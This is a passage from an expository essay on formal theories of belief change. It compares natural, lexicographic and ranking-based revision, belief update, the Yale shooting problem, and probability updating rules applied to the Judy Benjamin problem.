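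The mistake happens at step 3. Seeing a red animal should have made "red and not a bird" more plausible than "neither red nor a bird", but natural revision leaves them tied. Step 3 changes the order of only one of the six pairs formed by the four worlds. Breaking the tie as well would change two pairs but preserve the belief that Fred is red, so the smallest change to the ordering is not the best one.

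Natural revision can also make an agent hold on to a belief too firmly. In another of Rott's examples, someone believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. She learns that he is not French, which puts "Flemish" at distance 0, "French" at 1 and "neither" at 2. Then she learns that he is not Flemish. The nearest remaining world is the one where he is French, so she concludes that he is French, even though she had just learned that he isn't.

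Rott generalises from such cases in Observation 3. If a belief state includes the ordering that guides revision, then revisions that contradict earlier beliefs and change the state as little as possible have unacceptable consequences, because they treat information incoherently over time. The believer always accepts a new input, but she ranks it as low as she can, so she gives it up first at the next conflict and keeps older beliefs. Whether a consequence is unacceptable is a matter of judgment, but what happens to Fred's color or Barney's nationality would be hard to defend.

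### Larger changes to the ordering

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for successive revisions. In the table, p is the first input and r is the second. Each postulate about beliefs corresponds to a condition on how learning p may change the ordering.

| Postulate | Effect on beliefs | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If r implies p, learning p and then r gives the same beliefs as learning r alone. | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves. |
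| C2 | If r contradicts p, learning p and then r gives the same beliefs as learning r alone. | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If learning r alone would lead to believing p, it still does after learning p. | A world where p is true stays ahead of any world where p is false that it was ahead of. |
| C4 | If learning r alone would not lead to rejecting p, it still does not after learning p. | A world where p is true does not fall behind any world where p is false that it was level with. |

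Natural revision satisfies all four postulates, so they do not guarantee that the belief about Fred's color survives. They do not specify how far the worlds where p is true should move ahead of the worlds where it is false. Natural revision moves as few worlds as it can. Lexicographic revision, at the other extreme, puts every world where p is true ahead of every world where it is false. Jin and Thielscher describe it as the least conservative method that the postulates permit.

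Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions allow for something in between. They give each world a whole number, its rank, which is higher the less plausible the world is, and each input comes with a strength m. Jin and Thielscher use this variant of his rule:

- if p is true in w, new rank(w) = old rank(w) − the lowest old rank of any world where p is true;
- if p is false in w, new rank(w) = old rank(w) + m.

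Once the birdwatcher has learned that Fred is a bird and that he is red, the methods give these positions, with m = 1 for both inputs:

| World | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, a bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not red, a bird | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red, not a bird | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not red, not a bird | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When the expert rules out the two bird worlds, lexicographic revision and the ranking function both leave "red, not a bird" as the most plausible world, so the birdwatcher still believes that Fred is red. Both methods had changed three of the six pairs when she learned that Fred was red.

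Lexicographic revision also handles Barney well, since the believer concludes that he is neither French nor Flemish. But it gives new information too much weight. Suppose the birdwatcher has seen that Fred is red, and a reliable friend tells her that he is either not red or a phoenix. Under lexicographic revision, she must conclude that Fred is a phoenix, because after her sighting she treats every world in which he is red, however absurd, as more plausible than any world in which he is not. With a ranking function that treats phoenixes as implausible enough, she would conclude that she had misjudged the color. Jin and Thielscher think that lexicographic revision is suitable only when the believer has full confidence in the new evidence.

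Ranking functions avoid this, but they require numerical strengths. If the news that Barney is not French has strength 1, the believer ends up unsure whether he is French or neither. If it has strength 2, she concludes that he is neither. There must also be a rule for combining strengths when two people report the same thing. Suppose she already believes something with strength 3 and another witness reports it with strength 1. Spohn's original rule lowers the belief's strength to 1, while Jin and Thielscher's variant adds the two and gives 4. Adding seems right for independent witnesses, but not when one is repeating the other.

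Jin and Thielscher exclude natural revision by adding a postulate of independence. If learning r alone would not lead someone to believe that p is false, she must still believe p after learning p and then r. Hearing only that Fred is not a bird would not have led the birdwatcher to deny that he is red, so she must keep believing that he is red. In the ordering, learning p must break every tie between a world where p is true and a world where it is false.

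C2 is the most disputed of the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Konieczny and Pérez object to it with the example of a circuit that contains an adder and a multiplier. An engineer who knows nothing about the circuit learns that both parts work, and then that the adder does not. The second report contradicts the first, so C2 requires her to believe only what she would have believed on hearing the second report alone, which means she must give up her belief that the multiplier works.

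The circuit also shows why Parikh's relevance axiom conflicts with these postulates. Once the engineer believes that both parts work, her beliefs split into one about the adder and one about the multiplier. Parikh's axiom therefore requires her to keep the belief about the multiplier, but C2 requires her to give it up.

Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by asking why learning p should reorder the worlds where p is false if it does not reorder the worlds where p is true. They also show that only C2, of the four postulates, excludes the trivial update, which is a reason to keep it. The engineer would keep her belief about the multiplier if she had learned about the two parts in separate reports. With m = 1 for each, "only the multiplier works" has rank 1 and "neither works" has rank 2. If one report covers both parts, the two worlds tie at rank 1. It seems wrong for her belief to depend on whether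 the news came in one report or two.

### When the world itself changes

Throughout these examples, Fred and Barney stay the same and only the information about them improves. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argue that changes in the facts themselves, such as a 5% increase in an employee's salary, require a different operation, which they call update, or belief update.

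In their best-known example, someone looks into a badly lit room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. She can't tell which. She tells a robot to make sure the book is on the floor, so the robot moves the book if it is on the table and otherwise does nothing. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through what she should believe afterwards. The input "the book is not on the table" is compatible with her beliefs, so AGM revision requires her to keep them all, including the belief that exactly one of the two is on the table. She must then conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the magazine was on the floor to begin with, it is still there, because the robot moved only the book.

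Katsuno and Mendelzon's solution is to change each possible world separately and then pool the results:

| Possible world before | Nearest world with the book on the floor |
|---|---|
| Book on the table, magazine on the floor | Both on the floor |
| Magazine on the table, book on the floor | The same world, since nothing needs to change |

She now believes that the book is on the floor and has no opinion about the magazine. In symbols, let [K] be the set of worlds in which everything in K is true. Then

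- revision: [K*p] = the worlds where p is true that are nearest to K as a whole;
- belief update: [K⋄p] = the union, over every w in [K], of the worlds where p is true that are nearest to w.

In this example, revision changes her beliefs less than belief update does. Revision retracts nothing, whereas update gives up the belief that exactly one of them is on the table. Update instead minimises the change in the room. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) still describes Katsuno and Mendelzon's account as the standard formal treatment.

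In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Bonanno (2024) compares the two lists of postulates and finds that they mostly match, but two postulates are stronger for revision. Of these two, only Vacuity matters for the robot. In revision, a believer has to keep all her beliefs whenever the input is compatible with them, but in update she has to do so only if she already believed the input.

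Belief update does not handle every change in the world correctly, so the division between revision for static worlds and update for changing ones is too simple. Lang gives a counterexample in *Belief Update Revisited*. Someone believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. The office must now be empty, but belief update does not give this result. In the world where Alice was in and Bob was already out, "Bob is out" is true without any change, so update keeps that world as a possibility and leaves open whether Alice is in. Seeing Bob leave showed that he had been inside, but belief update cannot use this information about the past. Lang argues that an input to belief update is an order to make something true, which a robot carries out without reporting back.

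Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, treat prediction and observation as separate steps. The reasoner first works out where an action could lead from each state she considers possible, then removes the resulting states that conflict with what she observes. They also allow an action to be impossible in some states. Bob cannot walk out of an office he isn't in, so when he walks out, the reasoner rules out the state in which only Alice was there and correctly concludes that the office is now empty.

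Sentences can also include dates. "Bob is in the office" changes its truth value when he leaves, but "Bob is in the office at three o'clock" never does. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern point out that revision requires the truth values of sentences to stay fixed, but the world itself can change. They prove that with dated sentences, belief update comes very close to AGM revision, failing only the requirement that the ordering compare every pair of alternatives. The alternatives are now whole histories, and the ordering that reproduces belief update prefers histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. Much of the difference between update and revision therefore comes from the language used to describe the situation, but the preference for late abnormalities is a substantial assumption about the world.

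### Which world is nearest?

Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates do not define "nearest". Aravanis proves that some operations satisfy all the postulates and still put the magazine on the table, because they rank the world where the two objects have swapped places as nearer than the world where both are on the floor.

Winslett had proposed a specific measure of nearness between worlds in 1988, called the possible models approach. The difference between two worlds is the set of atoms on which they disagree. One world is nearer to w than another if its difference from w is a proper subset of the other's. In the room example, putting both objects on the floor changes only the book's position, while swapping them changes both the book's and the magazine's, so the first is nearer. The measure compares sets by inclusion, not by size. If one candidate changes only a and another changes b and c, neither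 is nearer, and the believer has to allow for both.

This gives sensible results unless the input contains "or". Suppose someone drops an object onto a chessboard. Before the drop, it touched neither color. Now it touches a white square or a black one, and it could easily have landed across both.

| After the drop | What changes | Nearest? |
|---|---|---|
| Touches white only | {white} | Yes |
| Touches black only | {black} | Yes |
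| Touches both | {white, black} | No, because {white} and {black} are proper subsets |

So the believer becomes certain that the object is not touching both colors, although nothing she learned supports this. Herzig (2005), in *On updates with integrity constraints*, applies the same calculation to a murder, where a detective who supposes that the butler or the gardener did it can never suspect that they did it together.

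Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten belief update operations from the literature and found that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. They also require that an operation not turn "or" into "one or the other but not both", and check how it handles general laws about the world. They judge only two of the ten satisfactory. Zhang and Foo (1996), in *Updating Knowledge Bases with Disjunctive Information*, are less critical of the postulates and propose two ways to fix the handling of "or" that satisfy them.

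Lang describes another option, which keeps the values of the atoms that the input does not mention and lets the mentioned atoms take any values that make the input true. The object on the chessboard may then touch either color or both. But the same rule works badly when the input is an order. If a robot is told to make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor, and the book is already there, the rule allows it to put the book on the table and the magazine on the floor. Under Winslett's measure the robot would do nothing, which is clearly better. The two cases need different measures of change, and the word "or" in the input is not enough to determine which one to use.

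### The Yale shooting problem

To predict the outcome of several events in a row, a reasoner could minimise change over the whole sequence. Hanks and McDermott tested this idea in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start.

Their rules say that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him, and that facts persist through events unless something abnormal happens. An abnormality is a fact that stops being true because of an event. No rule connects waiting with any change. The reasoner then considers the histories that fit these rules and have as few abnormalities as possible, in the sense that no other history has only some of the same ones. There are two:

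| Moment | History in which the shot kills | History in which the gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The abnormality | Shooting ends "alive" | Waiting ends "loaded" |

Reasoning backwards from the end shows how the gun could become unloaded without anyone unloading it. If the shot changes nothing, the person is still alive, so the gun was not loaded when it was fired and must have become unloaded during the wait. This history has an abnormality during the wait instead of at the shooting. Each history therefore has exactly one abnormality, and neither comparing the sets of abnormalities nor counting their members favors one history over the other. The reasoner can conclude only that the person is dead or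 alive. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in three different logics and with two ways of representing time, so the problem is not specific to one formalism.

Yoav Shoham proposed to repair this by preferring outcomes in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The shot comes after the wait, so the person dies. Friedman and Halpern found the same preference built into belief update. The preference works for prediction but is less convincing for explanation. Suppose the shooter waits three times before firing, and the victim turns out to be unharmed. The preference implies that the gun came unloaded during the last wait, though there is no reason to favor that wait over the other two. Hanks and McDermott add that if years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They note that logicians can write such preferences into their formal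 systems, but complain that the preferences then need a separate justification for each problem, and that the minimality criterion becomes the "real theory of reasoning".

Causal information gives a better reason for rejecting the self-unloading gun, one that doesn't depend on when the abnormalities occur. Suppose the rules also state which events cause which changes, and allow a fact to change only if something causes it to. Loading causes the gun to be loaded, and shooting causes death if the gun is loaded. Waiting causes no change, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies.

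The same information helps determine the side effects of a single action. Herzig discusses a lamp with two switches that is on exactly when both are in the same position. Suppose both switches are up and someone flips the first one down. Either the lamp goes out or the second switch moves too. Both outcomes change two things, and Winslett's measure does not favor either. People immediately conclude that the lamp goes out, because they know that the switches control the lamp and not the reverse. The rule that the lamp is on exactly when the switches match does not contain this information, because it doesn't distinguish cause from effect.

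Michael Thielscher, whose work Aravanis describes, therefore adds rules that have a direction, such as "moving the first switch down turns the lamp off, provided that the second switch is up". He argues that a reasoner also needs a law of persistence for everything that neither the action nor its indirect effects change. Aravanis suggests that a version of Parikh's relevance axiom could serve as this law, protecting every fact that no chain of causal rules connects with the input. Minimal change then applies only to facts that the causal rules don't affect, and someone who knows the domain has to supply those rules.

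## Changing probabilities as little as possible

Someone who is 80% sure that a client is coming also needs a rule for changing that number when she learns something new. The usual rule is to treat the new information as a constraint, which serves as the success condition, and adopt the probability distribution closest to the old one that satisfies it. The constraint may set the probability of an event, either at 1 if the event has definitely happened or at some lower figure. It may also set a conditional probability, such as the chance of a delay if it snows. Most of the usual measures of change select the same distribution when the constraint is on the probability of an event, but they select different ones when it is on a conditional probability.

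### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, describe a theft with four suspects, each with a probability of 1/4. Two of them are left-handed. If a detective learns for certain that the thief is left-handed, she conditions on this by dropping the two right-handed suspects and scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1, which gives 1/2 each.

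Conditioning is also the smallest change as measured by KL(new‖old). Let E be the event she has learned. Every candidate distribution gives E probability 1, and for all of them

KL(new‖old) = KL(new‖old conditioned on E) + log(1/old(E))

The logarithm is the same for every candidate, and the KL term on the right is zero only if the new distribution is the old one conditioned on E. KL(old‖new) cannot be used to single out conditioning, because it is infinite for every distribution that rules out a suspect she had considered possible.

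Evidence is rarely that conclusive. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of a radio listener who knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. Having heard the voice, she thinks it was probably Olivier, but she couldn't list the vocal features that persuaded her, so she has no event to condition on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Divide the outcomes into groups E₁, E₂ and so on, let the experience set the new probability of each group, and keep the proportions within each group as they were:

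new(A) = Σ new(Eᵢ) · old(A given Eᵢ)

Suppose the detective's evidence makes it 80% likely that the thief is left-handed, and later evidence makes it 70% likely that the thief is a woman. Jeffrey's rule gives these probabilities:

| | Left-handed woman | Left-handed man | Right-handed woman | Right-handed man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left-handed: 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
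| Woman: 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The probability that the thief is left-handed is still 0.8 at the end, and the detective would reach the same probabilities if the evidence came in reverse order. Diaconis and Zabell prove that the order makes no difference exactly when neither update, on its own, would change the probabilities that the other sets.

Jeffrey's rule is a smallest change because KL divergence splits into a part between the groups and a part within them:

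KL(new‖old) = KL(new‖old) between the groups + Σ new(Eᵢ) · KL(new‖old) within Eᵢ

KL(new‖old) is the sum of the divergence between groups and the average divergence within them, weighted by the groups' new probabilities. The evidence fixes the new probability of each group, so it fixes the first term. The second term is zero if the believer keeps the old proportions within each group, which is Jeffrey's rule. KL(old‖new) splits in the same way, but with the groups' old probabilities as weights, so minimizing it also gives Jeffrey's rule.

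Diaconis and Zabell prove that Jeffrey's rule also minimises the sum of absolute differences and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. It minimises every other f-divergence too, a large family of measures that depend on the ratio between the new and old probability of each outcome. Other distributions can also minimise the sum of absolute differences. After the evidence about left-handedness, the detective could assign 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 and 0 to the four suspects, clearing the right-handed man for no reason, and the sum would be 0.6, the same as under Jeffrey's rule. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* also finds this measure too rough to single out one distribution.

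Diaconis and Zabell conclude from these results that Jeffrey's rule agrees with "virtually every minimum-distance rule". Squared distance, the sum of the squared differences, is an exception. It is not an f-divergence, and it spreads a change equally over the outcomes in a group rather than in proportion to their probabilities. If the detective used it to update on evidence that the thief is probably a woman, she would add 0.1 to each woman's probability and subtract 0.1 from each man's. The right-handed man's probability would drop to zero, which is far too strong a conclusion from that evidence.

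Even where all the f-divergences agree, the rule can be the wrong one to use, because it assumes that the evidence doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group. If the witness who noticed the thief's left hand also thought the thief was a man, the two left-handed suspects should not remain equally probable. Diaconis and Zabell insist that the believer has to check this assumption herself and that mathematics cannot help. They call the search for the closest distribution "mechanical updating" because it skips this check.

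### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, borrowed a scene from the film *Private Benjamin* to test the procedure on a conditional probability. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. The terrain consists of Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Before her radio goes dead, her own headquarters tells her that it doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area. The problem is to determine how likely she should now think it is that she is in Blue territory.

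Grove and Halpern (2013) report in *Probability Update* that van Fraassen put the question to many seminars and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered that the probability is still 1/2.

The old probabilities are 1/2 for Blue and 1/4 for each Red area. Let r be the new probability of Red. The message requires probabilities of 3r/4 for Red Headquarters and r/4 for Red Second Company, but it does not fix r. The constraint therefore fixes the proportions within a group but not the probability of the group, which is the reverse of the situation in Jeffrey's rule.

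For KL(new‖old), the divergence within Red is 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131. The whole divergence is therefore

KL(new‖old) between Blue and Red + 0.131 · r

If Judy leaves Red at 1/2, the total is 0.0654. If she lowers r a little, the second term shrinks, while the first initially grows very slowly. The total is smallest, at 0.0633, when the odds of Blue to Red are e^0.131, or 1.14 to 1, which puts Blue at 0.533. The change counts as smaller because Judy has moved some probability out of Red, where she had to redistribute it.

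KL(old‖new) weights the rearrangement within Red by the old probability of Red, which is fixed at 1/2. Lowering r therefore doesn't reduce the divergence, and the probability of Blue stays at 0.500.

Squared distance depends on how she lists the areas. If Blue is a single item with probability 1/2, she minimises

(1/2 − r)² + (3r/4 − 1/4)² + (r/4 − 1/4)²

The minimum is at r = 6/13, which gives Blue a probability of 0.538. If she lists the two Blue areas separately, any change in Blue's probability is split equally between them, and the squares of the two halves add up to half the square of the whole change. The term (1/2 − r)² becomes (1/2 − r)²/2, the minimum moves to r = 4/9, and Blue's probability rises to 0.556. It is hard to see why the border between the two Blue areas should matter, since the message was not about it.

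| Measure of change | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 | 0.362 | 0.121 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| Squared distance, Blue as one half | 0.538 | 0.346 | 0.115 |
| Squared distance, Blue as two quarters | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

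A figure of 0.500 means that Judy has learned something about where she might be if she is in Red territory, but nothing about whether she is there. She has also become more confident that she is safe if the figure is any of the higher ones.

### Should she feel safer?

Van Fraassen had been sympathetic to minimising KL(new‖old), but he called the rise in Blue's probability a "glaring feature" of the solution. The rise is larger when the message is more alarming. If the odds for Red Headquarters are 7 to 1, the probability of Blue rises to 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the odds increase without limit. He joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking.

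The probability of Blue also rises if the odds favor the Second Company area, and stays at 1/2 only if the odds are even. Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy should raise the probability of Blue in advance if she knows that a message with uneven odds is coming but doesn't know the odds. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call a method deceptive if there is some event whose probability falls whenever new information of a given kind changes any probabilities. Judy can work out beforehand that every message that changes her mind will make Red less likely. If she thinks such a message is possible, she already has a reason to put Red below 1/2, so 1/2 was not really her degree of belief. This seems to be the most serious objection to minimizing KL(new‖old), and it applies to information about conditional probabilities in general, for any old distribution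 that gives every outcome some chance.

Vasudevan later interpreted the method more favorably. According to *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019), he described it as a kind of charity towards the informant, in which Judy assumes the message leaves out nothing relevant.

The best argument for the rise in Blue's probability came from Peter Williams, and van Fraassen added it to his paper in a footnote. Suppose headquarters is certain that if Judy is in Red territory, she is in the Headquarters Company area. That seems to tell her that she is not in the Red Second Company area. She can condition on this, and since Blue had twice the probability of Red Headquarters, Blue goes to 2/3. Minimizing KL(new‖old) moves Blue smoothly toward the same figure as the odds increase. If Judy instead kept Blue at 1/2 even at odds of a million to one, she would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty.

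Defenders of maximum entropy, the tradition behind KL(new‖old), can also appeal to a counting argument. If we divide the whole map into small equal squares, we can consider every set of squares that contains three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. There are fewer ways to meet this condition with a large number of Red squares, so on average the sets contain more Blue squares than Red ones. As the squares get smaller, the Blue share approaches 0.551. This supports raising the probability of Blue, though not to exactly 0.533, but only if counting sets of squares is a good model of Judy's ignorance.

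In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn reject the step from "if you are in Red, you are in Headquarters" to "you are not in Red Second Company". In their example, Sarah and Marian plan evening drinks at a hotel, and Sarah thinks they can sit inside if it rains. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area in that case, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks at the hotel. Sarah now gives zero probability to rain together with drinks, but it would be absurd for her to think rain less likely. Conditioning on "either it will not rain or there will be no drinks" would lower her probability of rain.

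They propose that Judy treat the message in the same way, using Richard Bradley's rule of Adams conditioning. The rule changes the conditional probabilities within Red but keeps the probability of Red fixed, so Blue stays at 1/2. It is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, with new probabilities of 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. All the f-divergences agree again if the constraint includes "Blue stays at 1/2", so the argument about Judy is largely about the success condition rather than the measure.

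Douven and Romeijn don't think that the probability of the "if" part should always stay the same. Kate believes that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he could have shot anyone. A police inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate should probably conclude that he is not the robber. For such cases they use the Hellinger distance with weights:

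Σ wᵢ · (√oldᵢ − √newᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ measures how unwilling the believer is to change the probability of outcome i, so it plays the role of entrenchment in belief sets. Their numerical example fits Kate's case if the inspector says only that the odds are 3 to 1 that Henry is the killer, given that he is the robber. The table gives the weights for the outcomes in which Henry fired the shot, and all other weights are 1.

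| Weight | Henry robbed the jeweller | Henry shot the jeweller |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, Kate comes to believe that Henry is a killer, and with a weight of 100 she practically clears him of the robbery. Douven and Romeijn admit that they have no rule for setting the weights and suggest that doing so may be an art. Kate therefore has to set them by her own judgment, so the measure cannot guide that judgment.

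Keeping the "if" part fixed also runs into trouble with wording. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, compares two messages that rule out exactly the same area:

- If you are in Red territory, you are certainly not in the Second Company area.
- If you are not in the Red Headquarters Company area, you are certainly not in the Red Second Company area.

If Judy keeps the probability of the "if" part unchanged in each case, the probability of Blue becomes 1/2 after the first message and 3/4 after the second. McCutcheon argues that without a story like Sarah's or Kate's, she should average over all the stories that might explain the message, and that in the case of certainty this gives Blue a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. He doubts that anyone will find an exact figure.

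### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

Grove and Halpern manage without a measure of change. They point out that van Fraassen treats the message as an order to Judy to adopt certain beliefs. They treat it as a fact about what headquarters believes, and Judy can condition on a fact. She proceeds as follows:

1. She considers every way in which headquarters might distribute its probabilities over the four areas, and treats them all as equally likely.
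2. She keeps only those that split Red 3 to 1.
3. She trusts headquarters, so for each area she adopts the average of the probabilities that remain possible.

In this model, the probability that headquarters gives to Blue is independent of the ratio in which it splits Red's probability. Learning that ratio therefore leaves the average probability of Blue at 1/2, and Grove and Halpern prove that this holds for any ratio.

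Their model also explains the disagreement about certainty. Headquarters presumably rounds its figures, so "certain" means "within a tiny margin of certain". McCutcheon calculates that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 if the margin applies to the conditional probability of Red Headquarters given Red, but rises to 2/3 if it applies to the probability of Red Second Company itself. The two messages sound the same, but headquarters would also send the second if it had nearly ruled out Red altogether.

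The first step is the weak point because, as Grove and Halpern concede, there is no unique way to treat all distributions as equally likely. The result depends on which quantities describe them. McCutcheon objects that their choice is also unrealistic. It makes headquarters over 390 times as likely to assign Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, although a headquarters with good information would often be nearly certain that Judy was in Red territory. Still, the method makes Judy ask where the message came from and what else headquarters might have told her, which seems better than choosing a divergence without asking these questions.

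### Can axioms choose the direction?

One could also list the properties that a good rule should have and prove that only one measure has them. Zhao, in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, does this for information of the form "A is at least as likely as B". He has four axioms:

- Exchangeability: the order of two statements makes no difference if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other.
- Stationarity: a statement that the believer already accepts changes nothing.
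- Reduction: she ignores any outcomes that A and B have in common.
- Conservatism: if she had thought A less likely than B, she makes the two equally likely and goes no further.

Zhao proves that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it minimises the divergence of the prior from the posterior, KL(old‖new). In his example, someone believes that a die is fair and then learns that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 or 5 combined. She assigns 1/3 to the 1 and 1/9 each to the 3, 4 and 5. The 2 and the 6 stay at 1/6 because the statement was not about them. Minimising KL(new‖old) instead would raise them to 0.183, for the same reason that Blue rises in Judy's case. This method satisfies the other three axioms, so it must violate Exchangeability.

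Zhao notes that John Shore and Rodney Johnson had proposed minimising in the opposite direction in 1980. They too derived their method from axioms, one of which requires that separate information about independent matters leave them independent. We can test this with a table by Diaconis and Zabell. Suppose two shipments are each late with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and separate reports lower both figures to 1/3. KL(new‖old) gives a probability of 1/9, or 0.111, that both are late, so they remain independent. The sum of absolute differences gives 1/12, or 0.083. KL(old‖new) gives 0.130, so the owner now expects the shipments to be late together more often than by chance, though neither report gave her any reason to.

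Minimizing KL(old‖new) preserves the probabilities of outcomes that the new information is not about, while minimizing KL(new‖old) preserves independence. Both are reasonable goals for a small change. Diaconis and Zabell advise "considerable caution" about any claim that maximum entropy, which minimizes KL(new‖old), is the only correct method, and the same caution applies to minimizing KL(old‖new).

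Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, nevertheless argue that KL(old‖new) is privileged, because a believer who wants her probabilities to be as accurate as possible should use it. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a distribution by −log of the probability it gave to what happened. Judy's expected penalty for a new distribution, calculated from her old probabilities, is −Σ old · log(new), which differs from KL(old‖new) only by a constant. Minimising the divergence therefore selects the permitted distribution that she currently expects to be most accurate. But if the penalty is squared error, the same reasoning leads to squared distance, and so to 0.538 or 0.556 for Blue. Eva and colleagues avoid this by arguing separately that a conservative believer should use an f-divergence, so their case for a privileged measure is only as strong as their case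 for that restriction.

They also think that Judy should condition in the case of certainty. Under their two recommendations, Blue stays at 1/2 for any odds, however long, and then jumps to 2/3 at certainty, which Williams wanted to avoid. One of their reasons for conditioning is that a believer who doesn't do it is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, reply that the intuitive judgments about such conditionals may not expose a believer to a Dutch book.

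Small changes of probability can also undo each other, much as successive revisions of a plausibility ordering do. Zhao considers three outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A believer learns that the second is at least as likely as the third, and moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Then she learns that the first is at least as likely as the second, and moves to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which makes the second less likely than the third again. If she keeps hearing the two statements in turn, each correction violates the other statement, though by less each time. She could avoid this by keeping both statements as constraints and moving to the nearest distribution that satisfies them together, which gives each outcome 1/3. But then she has to remember everything she has been told, not just her current probabilities.

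*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) draws a more radical conclusion from the puzzle, that the rational response to information like Judy's is a family of distributions rather than a single one. Every distribution in such a family would make Red Headquarters three times as likely as Red Second Company, so Judy could rely on that. But if she had decided to light a fire only if the probability of Blue was at least 0.52, and the family's probabilities for Blue ranged from 0.500 to 0.533, she would not know whether to light it.

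## How the description of a situation affects which change is smallest

When Judy Benjamin used squared distance, she got one answer by listing Blue territory as a single area and another by listing it as two, although the terrain was the same. Anyone can test a measure of change for this fault by describing the situation in a second vocabulary that can express exactly the same things, applying the same rule, and translating the result back. If the result differs from the original one, which change is smallest depends partly on the vocabulary.

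### Counting flipped atoms

AGM theory leaves open where a plausibility ordering comes from. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, gets one by counting atoms. The smallest possible change to a world, in his view, is to flip the truth value of one atom, and he counts all atoms equally so as not to favor any. A believer who follows his rule proceeds like this:

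1. She starts with the worlds in which everything she believes is true.
2. If the new information is false in all of them, she adds every world that differs from one of them in a single atom.
3. She repeats step 2 until the new information is true in at least one world.
4. She keeps the worlds in which it is true and discards the rest.

Suppose someone believes that it is hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that it is not hot. She needs to change only that one belief, so she still concludes that it is rainy and windy.

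Now suppose her language replaces the basic words for rain and wind with "Minnesotan", which means "hot if and only if rainy", and "Arizonan", which means "hot if and only if windy". She can express everything she could before, and her old belief becomes "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". When she learns that it is not hot, she again flips one atom and concludes "not hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". Since it is not hot, "Minnesotan" now implies that it is not rainy and "Arizonan" that it is not windy, so she believes that it is not hot, not rainy and not windy.

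| World | Flips with hot, rainy, windy | Flips with hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, rainy, not windy | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | 1 |

Both results satisfy the AGM postulates, since Dalal proves that his rule meets all of them and they do not mention atoms. Dalal also tried to stop wording from affecting the result. Under his rule, logically equivalent sentences give the same result, and renaming the atoms makes no difference. Neither safeguard helps here, because "Minnesotan" groups the worlds differently from "rainy" and so is not just another name for it.

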